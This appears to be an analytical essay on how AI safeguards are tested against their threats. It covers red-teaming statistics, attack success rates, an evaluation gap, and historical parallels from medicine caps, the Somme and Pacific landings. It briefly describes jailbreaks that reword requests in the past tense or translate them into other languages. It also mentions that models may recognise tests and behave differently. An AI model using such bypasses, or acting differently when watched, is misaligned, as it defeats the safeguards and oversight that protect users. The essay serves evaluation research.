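# Whether Safeguards Are Tested Against the Threats They Are Meant to Stop

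## What it means to test a safeguard against its threat

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, usually test them before release for their potential to do harm. Part of this testing is capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do to judge whether it could contribute to a harm such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. If the results are worrying, the company adds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the system from causing or enabling the harm. The company may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor users, isolate the system from other computers, or add a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The system then undergoes red-teaming, in which people or automated programs play the adversary and look for ways past the safeguards. A jailbreak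 is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments partly base decisions about releasing a model on such evaluations. Yet testers almost never face the threat itself. A company cannot recruit a terrorist group to find out whether its chatbot would help one, so it measures a proxy, such as the chatbot's answers to a list of dangerous questions or the success of hired experts in two weeks of attacks. The value of the test depends on how closely the proxy resembles the threat.

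### The medicine bottle

A bottle of pills with a child-resistant cap shows the difference between a capability evaluation, a safeguard and red-teaming. Working out how many pills would seriously harm a small child is a capability evaluation. The cap is the safeguard. Giving children the closed bottle and asking them to open it is red-teaming, and American law requires this test.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) prescribes a test with 50 to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, who work in pairs somewhere familiar, such as their nursery school. Each child gets five minutes with the package. The tester then opens another one in front of them without explaining how, tells any pair that hasn't used their teeth that they may, and gives them five more minutes. A package can pass even if some children open it. In a test of 200 children, up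 to 30 may open it in the first five minutes and up to 40 by the end, which corresponds to the 85 and 80 percent thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015).

The children in the test also differ from the children at risk. Chen, Bello and colleagues (2018), in *Chasing red herrings*, a study of packaging design, point out that two-year-olds are the age group most often involved in calls to American poison centres. They presume that the regulator chose older children because they are stronger and more capable, and so a harder test of the cap than the children it is meant to stop.

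The test also differs from home use in that an adult has always closed the bottle properly. At home, an adult with stiff hands may leave the cap off, and then the packaging does not achieve its purpose, as the commission's chair, Ann Brown, told Packaging World. The commission wrote its original requirements before such caps were in wide use and, by its own account in the Federal Register (1995), without experience from actual homes. It later added a test in which adults aged 50 to 70 must open and reclose the package.

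### From a threat to a claim of safety

Testing a safeguard against a threat starts with a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause the harm, with which skills and resources, and by which steps. Testers then choose a proxy for the attacker or the harm in that account and run the test. The developer bases a claim on the result, such as "this system is safe."

The threat model can omit something, as the first rules for medicine bottles did by not considering adults who find the cap too difficult. The proxy can be weaker than the real threat. For example, a fixed list of known jailbreaks is a poor substitute for an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes method in response. The claim can also be stronger than the result supports, as when "our testers did not succeed in two weeks" is reported as "attackers cannot succeed". A safety case is a structured argument,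 backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, the developer has to state and defend the inference from the test result to the claim.

Testers can also run a test too weakly to show what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaw on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

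For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need not find everything a model could do if they can reliably find more than attackers will, for example because only the testers can use a version without safety training. They lose that advantage once somebody steals or publishes the model's parameters, and against a state with large resources it may never have existed. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluations at the time of writing fell short of this standard anyway.

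### How much a clean result proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions a test must meet to support a claim about a system in use. The test must have enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. Its inputs must represent those the system will receive after release. Good behaviour on the tested inputs must also carry over to untested ones.

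Only the need for enough trials reduces to arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of some kind of request, and testers send *n* independent requests of that kind. The chance that every answer comes back harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

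*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a safeguard allows no harmful answers in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its harm rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such trials, the bound is about 1 percent. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no harmful answers gives a bound of 0.57 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on how serious the harm is and how many such requests the service receives. If the true rate were that high, a service receiving a million of these requests would give about 5,700 harmful answers.

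The bound doesn't show how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. Suppose a risky system has a harm rate of 0.1 percent and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.05 percent. The risky system would pass all 520 prompts with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, about 59 percent, and the acceptable one with probability 0.9995⁵²⁰, about 77 percent, so the ratio is about 0.77. Someone who began at even odds that the system was risky should lower that chance only from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

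Now let the two rates be 1 percent and 0.5 percent. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.5 percent and 7 percent, and the ratio drops to roughly 0.07. Even odds become a 7 percent chance that the model has the higher rate. (A clean run would be surprising at 0.5 percent too, so it really points to something lower than either.) The same 520 prompts are strong evidence about a common failure and next to none about a rare one. Kaur's figures show how quickly the requirement grows:

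| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts all come back clean | Clean prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold towards half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

If a test can use at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic misuse is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates. If one is, a longer list of prompts will not help, and the case for safety has to rest on another kind of evidence.

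All of this assumes independent trials, but test prompts are rarely independent. Many come from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the rest. If each template produces 25 prompts, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. By the same reasoning, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the answer to the last, has carried out one trial.

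### Requests that resemble real ones

A large test can still sample the wrong requests. If every harmful answer comes from a type of request that is common in use but almost absent from the test, the system will pass and still do harm every day. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a second list, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

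The people in the collection were mostly ordinary users, and a list of attacks should look different from requests for recipes, so the difference is weaker evidence against the attack lists than it seems. A better test would compare the lists with messages from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. So whether the standard attack lists resemble real attacks is unknown.

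Even on the subject a test covers, a model may behave well only when requests are worded in certain ways. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. The model had learned to refuse some wordings of a request but not others.

A more serious problem arises when a test leaves out a whole category of harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) calls this the threat-model coverage gap. Automated red-teaming finds more failures than human red-teaming on standard benchmarks, and finds them faster, but it searches a set of harms that people chose beforehand, so searching harder does not reveal a missing category. A well-known example from medicine is the pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger that estimates oxygen in the blood. Its makers calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people,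 and for them the calibration was sound. Decades into its use, researchers reported that the device showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad tried the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, meaning its parameters are public. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests from HarmBench in English. When the same requests were put in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3 percent. The experiment is small and rough. One program translated the prompts, another labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers. The 375 trials also repeat the same 75 requests in five languages, so they are not independent, and the reported significance (*p* = 0.0013) overstates the strength of the evidence. Even so, the model gave some unsafe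 answers in all five languages, and a company that tested only in English would have found none.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red-team results are often summarized as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Companies and researchers use this rate to say that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard has helped. But the rate depends on the attacks and the scoring as much as on the system, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly comparisons based on it can mislead.

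Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which had success rates of 89 and 31 percent. For the apparent winner, the original experimenters had drawn 392 answers to each request and judged the most harmful-looking one, while for the loser they had drawn only one answer. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another. They also sent unaltered harmful requests 50 times each to a small version of Meta's Llama 2, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and got at least one apparent success on 83 percent of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier large study had reached 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge.

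A test may use requests that aren't harmful. One list of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which no company's rules plausibly forbid, and only one of its ten prompts on political activity was judged a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The judge that scores the answers, now often another AI model, can also make mistakes. In a worked example, two systems each give in to half of all attacks, and the judge correctly scores 80 percent of each system's answers. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured rates of successful attacks are 60 and 46 percent.

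Kaur adds an objection that would hold even if everyone counted the same way. If an attack method gets harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 90 percent of acceptable ones, its failure gives testers no evidence about which kind of model they have. If it works on 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failure makes the odds that the model is acceptable nine times higher. To learn which kind of method they have, testers must try it on a model already known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well the attack worked on them.

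### The gap between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk afterwards. They trace it to three limits. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Second, scores do not predict behaviour with real users. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, while scoring about the same on benchmarks. Third, no set of tests made in advance can cover all the ways so many people will use a system.

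They also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the team had little time or access. They find limited evidence on whether the measures work once a system is in use, because too few organisations report incidents or monitor what happens after release. Their review covers research published before December 2025.

Older fields have narrowed the same gap. According to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), evaluation historically improved safety when it tracked real-world risks, and testing before release must be combined with monitoring afterward. Reports of medical devices failing patients of particular races led US health officials to write new guidance on whom manufacturers should include in their trials.

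### Passing, resisting, reducing harm

Statements about safeguards often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the safeguard passed its test; that it resists real attackers, who choose their own methods and take as long as they like; and that it reduces harm.

All three have been studied for the medicine bottle, and the results differ. The caps have apparently prevented many deaths even though many children can open them. A cap passes the test if no more than 40 of 200 children defeat it. In homes, it delays children more than it stops them. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review of research on child deaths from poisoning, cites studies in which more than half of cases involved substances in packaging that met the standard. (If most medicine comes in such packaging, that share alone does not show that the caps are useless.) The same review cites a fall of nearly 45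 percent in fatal medicine poisonings among children under five after the caps were introduced. Chen and colleagues report that Consumer Product Safety Commission staff credit the rules with saving more than 900 children.

An AI model might refuse every dangerous question, both in a test and in use, and still prevent no harm, because the people asking find the answer in a textbook or get it from another model. The relevant measure of harm is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the AI system than with the other means they have. Counting refused prompts does not measure uplift; estimating it requires comparing people who have the system with people who do not.

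Five questions, put to each case in the same order, keep these claims apart:

1. What was the threat?
2. What did the test put in its place?
3. What did people conclude from the result?
4. What happened when the threat itself, or a closer stand-in, arrived?
5. What did they change afterwards?

With AI, it is often hard to tell what happened when the threat arrived. Someone who gets past a safeguard has no reason to report it, and a prevented attack leaves little to count. Two of the cases are therefore military. In both world wars, armies shelled or bombed defenders before an assault to destroy or suppress them, and commanders had to judge beforehand, from indirect signs, whether the bombardment had worked. A barrage is very different from a content filter, but in both cases people have to infer the state of a threat from a proxy. The commanders could also observe, within hours of the assault,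 how many defenders had survived.

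## The British bombardment before the Somme, 1916

On 24 June 1916, British artillery began shelling the German lines near the River Somme in northern France. The bombardment lasted a week, and the infantry attacked at 7.30 a.m. on 1 July. The British army suffered 57,470 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead, which remains its heaviest loss in a single day.

The bombardment was meant to protect the attacking infantry from German fire as they crossed No Man's Land, the open ground between the two front lines. General Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces in France, expected his artillery to cut the barbed wire and destroy the trenches and guns behind it. According to the National Army Museum's *1916*, a short history of that year's battles, the British thought that after such shelling their men "would simply have to walk over No Man's Land" to take the German trenches. This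 account fits an order of 28 June, when the headquarters of the Fourth Army, which was to make the main attack, told the leading infantry to press on without waiting for the cavalry if the Germans collapsed.

In April, the Fourth Army's commander, Sir Henry Rawlinson, had wanted to shell and occupy a strip about 2,000 yards deep, then pause to bring the guns forward. Haig feared that a pause would give the Germans time to bring up reinforcements, and pressed for deeper objectives. The final plan set both the first and second German positions as first-day objectives in the northern part of the front, so the same guns had to shell much more trench.

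### Which shells could defeat which defences

The Germans had been fortifying this ground for nearly two years. Haig's report on the battle, published as a *Supplement to The London Gazette* (Haig, 1916), described wire entanglements on iron stakes, many of them in two belts forty yards wide, with strands often almost as thick as a man's finger. The best weapon against most of it was the 18-pounder field gun firing shrapnel, a shell that bursts in the air and throws metal balls forward. Heavy shells could also cut gaps, but *The infantry cannot do with a gun less*, Marble's study of British artillery in the war, points out that they left craters that were also obstacles.

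The army had tested how well shrapnel cut wire. little bob's thread *BBC2 'The Somme 1916'*, on an online forum about the war, describes a trial at Calais in November 1915 and artillery notes that Haig's headquarters issued in June 1916. At Calais, shrapnel worked up to about 2,700 yards and failed beyond 3,000. According to the notes, the best range was 1,800 to 2,400 yards, and the shell had to burst four feet above the ground at the front edge of the wire. An error of five yards made the shell useless. A two-inch trench mortar cut wire better, but its crew had to work in the front line, where they were easy to hit.

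The method could work, but only with a well-maintained gun, an experienced crew and an observer who could see each burst. On the Somme, many crews were new, many barrels were worn, and some rain fell on each of the first six days.

The dugouts were a harder target. They lay 20 to 30 feet underground, roughly 50 yards apart, and each held about 25 men. The military history site Weapons and Warfare reports that the Germans had settled on six or seven yards of earth as enough to stop the heavier British shells, and gave the shelters more than one exit so that a blocked stairway would not trap the men inside. Only the heaviest howitzers, which drop shells steeply from above, had any chance of destroying them. Marble describes a 9.2-inch shell destroying a concrete dugout in 1917, but that dugout was only ten feet down, and he adds that destroying any large share of such defences took a long time.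 At 50-yard spacing, a single line of dugouts along the 22,000 yards of front that the British were attacking would have numbered about 440 and held 11,000 men. The British had 245 medium and heavy howitzers, according to Weapons and Warfare, and these also had to shell fortified villages, strongpoints and German batteries.

German machine-gunners sheltered in the same dugouts. They could fire from the lip of a shell hole, so flattening the trench above them achieved little. The artillery had to kill the crews underground or keep them there until the British infantry arrived. Some divisions tried to keep them underground with a creeping barrage, a line of shellfire that moves forward just ahead of the advancing troops. Others shelled the front trench until a fixed time and then moved their fire to the next target. The German crews then had as long to reach the surface as the British needed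 to cross no man's land.

To silence the German artillery, the British had to find it, mostly from the air, and then hit it with high-explosive shells from guns that could reach it. The Germans made this difficult by keeping many guns quiet during the bombardment and digging spare positions for them. According to the British official history, many German guns were also out of range of all but a few British ones. A contributor to little bob's thread still calls the effort inadequate and argues that the British wasted their medium guns' shells on empty trenches. He quotes Rawlinson himself, who said after the Battle of Loos in 1915 that success "depends largely upon keeping down the fire of the hostile artillery."

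### How thinly the fire was spread

The British fired about 1.5 million shells before the assault, two thirds of them shrapnel, according to the National Army Museum. In *The True Texture of the Somme* (1986), the historian John Terraine counts 1,732,873 shells over eight days, which probably includes the quarter of a million fired on 1 July, the day of the assault. Shrapnel was the army's main means of cutting wire, so its high share was not simply a mistake. But it left only about 500,000 other shells, mostly high explosive, for everything below ground or behind the trenches.

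The bombardment used 1,537 guns: 1,010 British field guns and light howitzers, 427 heavier pieces and 100 guns lent by the French. Over a front of 22,000 yards, that was one gun for every 14 yards. The British had one for every five or six yards at Neuve Chapelle, a smaller attack in March 1915 in which they quickly broke into the German line.

This comparison still overstates the strength of the Somme bombardment. At Neuve Chapelle the Germans held a single line of trench, so the length of trench to be shelled was about the same as the length of the front. On the Somme, about 300,000 yards of support trenches lay behind the 22,000 yards of front line. The 1,537 guns therefore had 322,000 yards of trench to cover, or about 210 yards each.

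| Attack | Yards per gun |
|---|---|
| Neuve Chapelle, March 1915 | 5.5 to 6 |
| Loos, September 1915 | 30 |
| Somme, counting only the length of front | 14 |
| Somme, counting all trenches | 210 |

The total of 1.5 million shells comes to 68 for each yard of front, but fewer than five for each yard of trench. Of those five, only about one and a half were not shrapnel. The guns also had to shell wire, villages and batteries from the same supply.

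The gun figures exaggerate the difference in one respect, because the bombardment at Neuve Chapelle was short, while each gun on the Somme had a week to hit its targets. Extra days of shelling help to destroy defences, but they do little to keep defenders underground during the attack, which depends on how many guns are firing at that moment. Rawlinson would have preferred a short, intense bombardment but did not have enough guns for one. The failures of 1915 were also a reason to shell for longer. Weapons and Warfare notes that the army blamed its failure at Festubert that May on insufficient destruction of the German defences. But a long bombardment gave the Germans time to mend wire at night and warned them that an attack was coming. Thomas Snow, a corps commander, told Haig "They know we are coming all right" when Haig asked how his preparations were going.

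### The missing source for 30 percent duds

Many accounts say that about 30 percent of the shells failed to explode. The National Army Museum's *Battle of the Somme* attributes the figure to unnamed "estimates." Terraine gave the same figure in 1986, also without a source. According to a contributor to little bob's thread, the official history mentions faulty ammunition but gives no figure. The 30 percent figure cannot be traced to any count of shells. Some German reports from the time say that half or more of the heavy shells were duds, so the true rate may have varied a good deal by type of shell and by place.

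Duds reduced the effect of the bombardment, but they cannot explain most of its failure. If 30 percent of the shells were duds, the number of working shells other than shrapnel fell from about 1.6 to 1.1 per yard of trench. Even 1.6 working shells per yard would not have destroyed shelters 20 feet underground.

### What the commanders knew beforehand

The British could not see whether the German soldiers in the dugouts were alive. Commanders had to infer it from surface damage, air photographs, prisoners, and reports from patrols and raids.

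British planners learned from intelligence reports in March and April 1916 that the Germans had very deep dugouts under their front trenches, and for a time the planners became less optimistic. By late June, other reports suggested that the German army was running short of good troops, and the planners made their plans more ambitious again. But the Germans had six divisions in reserve opposite the British, twice as many as British intelligence had found.

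Many patrols correctly reported that the German wire was cut, but most went out in the dark, and their number and quality varied between divisions. On 30 June, a few hours before the attack, the Rangers, a London battalion, reported that all the wire in front of them was gone. According to little bob's thread, large stretches were intact, and when the men reached the wire they found that the Germans had repaired other parts.

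Haig later wrote that some 70 raids in the week before the attack had kept him "well informed as to the enemy's dispositions." But those raids took place between Gommecourt, at the northern end of the battle front, and Ypres in Belgium, mostly against trenches that the British were not about to attack. He could learn little from them about the dugouts at Thiepval or La Boisselle.

During the bombardment, the gunners of III Corps, in the centre, reported that they could not cut the more distant wire, and that trying would use up shells they needed for the nearest belts. The report apparently never reached Rawlinson's headquarters. The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson suggest that nobody in III Corps expected to get as far as the distant wire, so the news caused no alarm there. Rawlinson's staff therefore went on planning for an advance that the gunners had said they could not prepare.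 The corps's 34th Division suffered more casualties on 1 July than any other Allied division.

### What happened on 1 July

In the north, the British exploded a large mine under Hawthorn Ridge ten minutes before the attack, which warned the Germans that it was coming. According to the National Army Museum, most of the infantry then could not keep up with the barrage as it moved on, which gave the Germans time to climb out of their dugouts and open fire. Near Thiepval, one machine gun fired 18,000 rounds that day.

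Uncut wire may have mattered less than the surviving defenders did, despite its prominence in popular accounts. A contributor to little bob's thread searched a published collection of that day's British war diaries and found the word "uncut" only 17 times. Where the diaries mentioned wire in front of the first trenches, they mostly described it as cut. They attributed the losses largely to German shellfire and to unharmed Germans emerging as the barrage lifted. The lanes the British had cut through their own wire added to the losses by funnelling men into narrow gaps at which the Germans could aim. A word search is a crude method, as the contributor admits, because diarists could describe intact wire in other ways and the units with the heaviest losses may have left the thinnest records.

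The 36th (Ulster) Division attacked between Thiepval and the River Ancre. It had excellent observation posts, and its gunners cleared the wire thoroughly. Its infantry overran the German front line and took a major strongpoint, the Schwaben Redoubt. But German artillery and the machine guns in Thiepval and across the river kept firing on the ground behind the infantry, so reinforcements and ammunition could not get through. The Germans counter-attacked and retook most of the ground that afternoon.

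### Why the south went differently

At the southern end of the British line, XIII Corps took the village of Montauban and all its other objectives, and XV Corps took Mametz. The French attacked beside them on both banks of the Somme and also succeeded, with 1,590 casualties. The Long, Long Trail's reference page *The Battles of the Somme, 1916* describes the attack north of Mametz as "an almost unmitigated failure."

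The French had 552 heavy guns and howitzers for a front of about six miles, roughly one for every 20 yards, compared with one for every 50 to 60 yards on the British front. The French also had far more high-explosive shells for their field guns and more experienced crews, and they had lent guns to the British right. French doctrine assigned long-range guns to attack German batteries during the assault and limited the infantry's objectives to what the artillery could prepare. South of the road from Albert to Bapaume, both the British and the French had to take only the first German position on the first day, so the guns there could concentrate on it.

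But the defence was weaker too. South of the river, a single German corps held 22 miles of line with no reserves. The British also had a good view of the German front trenches from their lines south of the Ancre, and a poorer one north of it. Any of these differences could have helped, and they occurred together, so the comparison cannot show how much the heavier bombardment achieved alone. The Allies had not silenced every German gun in the south, either. The infantry took the village of Mametz even though, Haig reported, German shells had levelled part of their starting trenches and they had to cross 400 yards of open ground.

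### The dispute among historians

Historians agree that the bombardment failed along much of the front, but they disagree about why. The National Army Museum stresses overconfidence and guns spread too thinly. Critics of Haig say the guns were spread thinly because he chose objectives deeper in the German defences. Weapons and Warfare defends him, arguing that he was preparing for several possible degrees of success, including a breakthrough. That was a reason to have cavalry ready, but the same supply of shells still had to cover the additional trenches.

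The historian Peter Barton puts more weight on defective munitions and German foreknowledge of the plan. He argued from documents in German archives that these had fatally compromised the attack, the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported before the battle's centenary.

Terraine rejects any single cause. He points to inexperience at every level, from munitions workers to generals, and to the skill of the German infantry and gunners, which he thinks British writers often ignore. He also notes that commanders without portable radios could not tell that an attack had failed, so they kept sending men after the first wave. This helps explain the number of casualties, but not why the defenders could still fire.

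The infantry's tactics are also disputed. Terraine quotes a British officer, Edward Spears, who watched from where the British and French armies met and saw British lines advance "rigid and slow" while French groups moved quickly and lost few men. Fourth Army's standard plan had men walk forward in waves, but it left commanders considerable freedom in how to cross no man's land, and not every unit walked. The French also had the better bombardment, so the contrast Spears saw does not show how much their tactics helped.

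Of these explanations, the best supported is that the British spread their fire over too many targets, because it rests on the numbers of guns and yards of trench and holds whatever the dud rate was. Haig could have avoided this by attacking fewer trenches, as Rawlinson had first proposed, but he could not have obtained many more guns by July. The Conversation's *Why the Battle of the Somme marks a turning point*, an article on the war economy, argues that Britain had by then mobilised most of its men but had barely begun to mobilise its firepower.

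### What the army changed

On 3 July, two days after the infantry attack began, Rawlinson wrote in a letter reprinted by the National Army Museum that heavy howitzers and trench mortars were what would smash the Germans in their deep dugouts. He had received only 25 of the 200 heavy mortars the army had promised him.

On 14 July the British attacked again, on a much shorter front. About two thirds as many guns as before fired on one eighteenth of the length of trench, which made the fire about twelve times as dense. The infantry crept to within 300 to 500 yards of the German trenches in the dark, attacked at 3.25 a.m. and had taken the ridge by mid-morning. Surprise and darkness contributed to the success, along with the guns.

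By the end of the battle, more commanders accepted that German batteries were a main target. Creeping barrages became an established way to keep defenders under cover while the infantry crossed, even where the shells could not kill them. In spring 1917 the army received large numbers of a new fuse, the 106, which burst a shell on contact and let high explosive cut wire without making deep craters. The army also had far more shells. According to Terraine, one British army fired 3,258,000 rounds in eight days at Messines in June 1917, nearly twice the eight-day total on the Somme.

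In response, the Germans began during the battle to hold the front line with fewer men and to rely on counter-attacks from behind it. After the battle, they ordered wire obstacles 60 to 200 metres deep in front of the first trench, so that even days of shelling would leave a tangle for attacking infantry to cross.

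## Bombardment before amphibious landings, 1943–1945

Between November 1943 and February 1945, American forces crossed the central Pacific by capturing fortified islands from the Japanese. Before troops landed on each island, warships and aircraft bombarded its defences. As on the Somme, this bombardment was the attackers' main protection, and the first men ashore had no artillery of their own. Many of the same commanders planned successive landings, so the series shows what they learned from a failure and how far they could apply it in the next landing.

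The US Marine Corps had written a manual for amphibious landings in 1934. *Getting the Shells to Fall Where You Want Them* (Hemler, 2020) describes problems it left unsolved. Naval guns fired on a flat path, which suited battles at sea, but near a beach a small error could drop a shell among the landing troops. Armour-piercing shells, which have a heavy case and a delayed fuse so that they explode inside a ship, buried themselves in the sand. The manual also allowed a long gap between the last shells hitting the beach and the first troops arriving.

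### Tarawa, November 1943

Betio, the main island of Tarawa Atoll, was small, flat and full of pillboxes and shelters made of steel and concrete or of logs and coral. Matthew Scott explains in a 2024 article for Marine Corps University Press that the island's commander expected a landing from the south or west and gave those beaches priority. American planners saw from air photographs that the northern, lagoon side was more weakly defended and chose to land there.

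Rear Admiral Howard Kingman, who commanded the bombarding ships, told a briefing before the landing that the navy did not intend merely to wreck or destroy the island: "Gentlemen, we will obliterate it." Carrier aircraft dropped 184 tons of bombs over the two days before the landing. On the morning of the landing, 20 November, three old battleships, four cruisers and nine destroyers shelled the island for a little over two hours. *Galvanic* (Cheser and Roland, 2020), a US Navy history of the operation, estimates that they fired 3,000 tons of shells.

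His confidence had some basis. According to *The Importance of GALVANIC*, a chapter of the Marine Corps' official history, no earlier landing had been supported by as much metal per square foot. But nobody had tried such fire against defences like Betio's, and the rehearsal at Efate, in the New Hebrides, could not provide that test. The ships practised their gunfire on a different beach from the one the Marines used, and the carrier aircraft were away on a raid.

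The planners kept the bombardment short because they feared the Japanese fleet. Japanese plans did call for island garrisons to hold out for three to seven days, so that the fleet could arrive and attack American ships that had to stay near the beach.

The first Marines crossed the reef in amphibious tractors, tracked vehicles that can float. About 1,500 men reached the beaches within fifteen minutes, and the Japanese stopped only 8 of the 87 tractors. Then the defenders recovered. Later waves came in ordinary boats, which could not clear the reef, and many men had to wade several hundred yards under fire. By nightfall about 5,000 Marines had landed, and 1,500 of them were casualties. The Americans took the island in 76 hours, and 1,027 of them died.

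### What the shells could and could not destroy

Cheser and Roland call the bombardment "a manifest failure". But Marine general Holland Smith, who commanded the landing troops across the Gilbert Islands, reported that the landing could not have succeeded without naval gunfire. Both judgements can be true because the bombardment's effect depended heavily on the target.

The fire worked best against targets in the open. Kiyoshi Ota, a captured Japanese ensign, told interrogators that it had devastated the anti-aircraft positions and shattered communications. Before dawn, the battleship *Maryland* had set off a huge explosion on the island and silenced a coastal battery for a time. In *Naval Gunfire Support of Amphibious Operations*, the retired Marine general Donald Weller credits *Maryland* and *Colorado* with destroying eight-inch coastal guns. The damage to communications probably helped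 prevent a Japanese counterattack on the first night, when the Marines held only a shallow strip of beach. A shell had killed the Japanese commander and his staff that afternoon, which must have helped too. The light losses of the first waves are less convincing evidence that the bombardment worked, because those waves landed on the side with weaker defences.

Ota also said that men in shelters and covered positions had been safe from both bombs and shells. The ships had mostly fired high-capacity shells, which carry a large explosive charge and burst on contact. These are dangerous to men and guns in the open but do little to a thick roof. Time's *World Battlefronts Battle of the Pacific Profit Loss* reported during the war that much of the fire only threw more sand on top of the fortifications. According to the official history, only an armour-piercing shell with its fuse in the base, falling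 at a steep angle, could penetrate the strongest positions. Nine of the sixteen bombarding ships were destroyers, and Weller reports that destroyers' five-inch guns could pierce at most two feet of reinforced concrete, even at short range.

The other weakness was that the plan, apart from some selected targets, was to saturate areas of the island. Gunners who shift from one area to the next cannot tell whether they have destroyed a particular bunker, and their commanders cannot work it out from the tons fired.

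Finally, the bombardment stopped too soon. The tractors were slower than planned, and smoke hid them from the flagship, so Rear Admiral Harry Hill ordered a ceasefire at 8.54 for fear of hitting them. The first tractor reached the beach at 9.10. The Japanese used the interval to take up their battle stations, as German machine-gunners had on the Somme. A gunnery officer on the destroyer *Dashiell*, inside the lagoon, complained afterwards that his crew could see the tractors clearly and should have been allowed to keep firing.

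### The replica fortifications in Hawaii

Popular accounts often say that the navy then built copies of Betio's defences on Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island, and made its ships practise until they could destroy the copies. Naval and Marine Corps histories support the separate parts of this story better than the story as a whole.

On Betio, Marine language officers found plans and specifications for some of the defences, and engineers examined the wreckage. According to the official history, the Americans used this information to build sample blockhouses and test how much they could withstand, and the experiments improved naval gunfire and infantry tactics in time for the next operation, about ten weeks later. The history does not give the site, the weapons or the results. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) places replicas of the Tarawa beach defences at Makua, Oahu.

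The firing range on Kahoolawe was in use before the problem it supposedly solved arose. The battleship *Pennsylvania* fired the first rounds there in late September 1943, about two months before Tarawa, according to an article on naval gunfire published by the U.S. Naval Institute. The course ran from noon to midnight and included targets both in plain sight and behind a slope. It also included a five-minute pause in firing to check whether the crew had allowed for a current of almost five knots. When an observer ashore directed the fire, the ship had to hit the target by its third salvo. Eventually, every destroyer had to pass the course before going to the forward area. According to the newspaper item *Kahoolawe Ranks Most Bombarded Island In Pacific*, more than 800 ships fired there.

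The main lessons about shells, range and aim came from studying the battle of Tarawa, so the trials may mostly have served to refine them. Officers concluded that ships should come closer, fire for days rather than hours, use armour-piercing shells against covered positions, and keep firing at each position until they had destroyed it. But some ships at Tarawa had already come within 2,000 yards of the island, so short range could not have been enough without aimed fire. Short range also conflicted with the advice about steeply falling shells, because a gun firing at full power from close by sends its shell almost flat. Later crews mostly preferred close range for its accuracy.

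Practice at Kahoolawe tested whether a ship could hit a target at a known position, but it was a much poorer test of whether anyone could find a target the enemy had hidden.

### Roi-Namur and Kwajalein, early 1944

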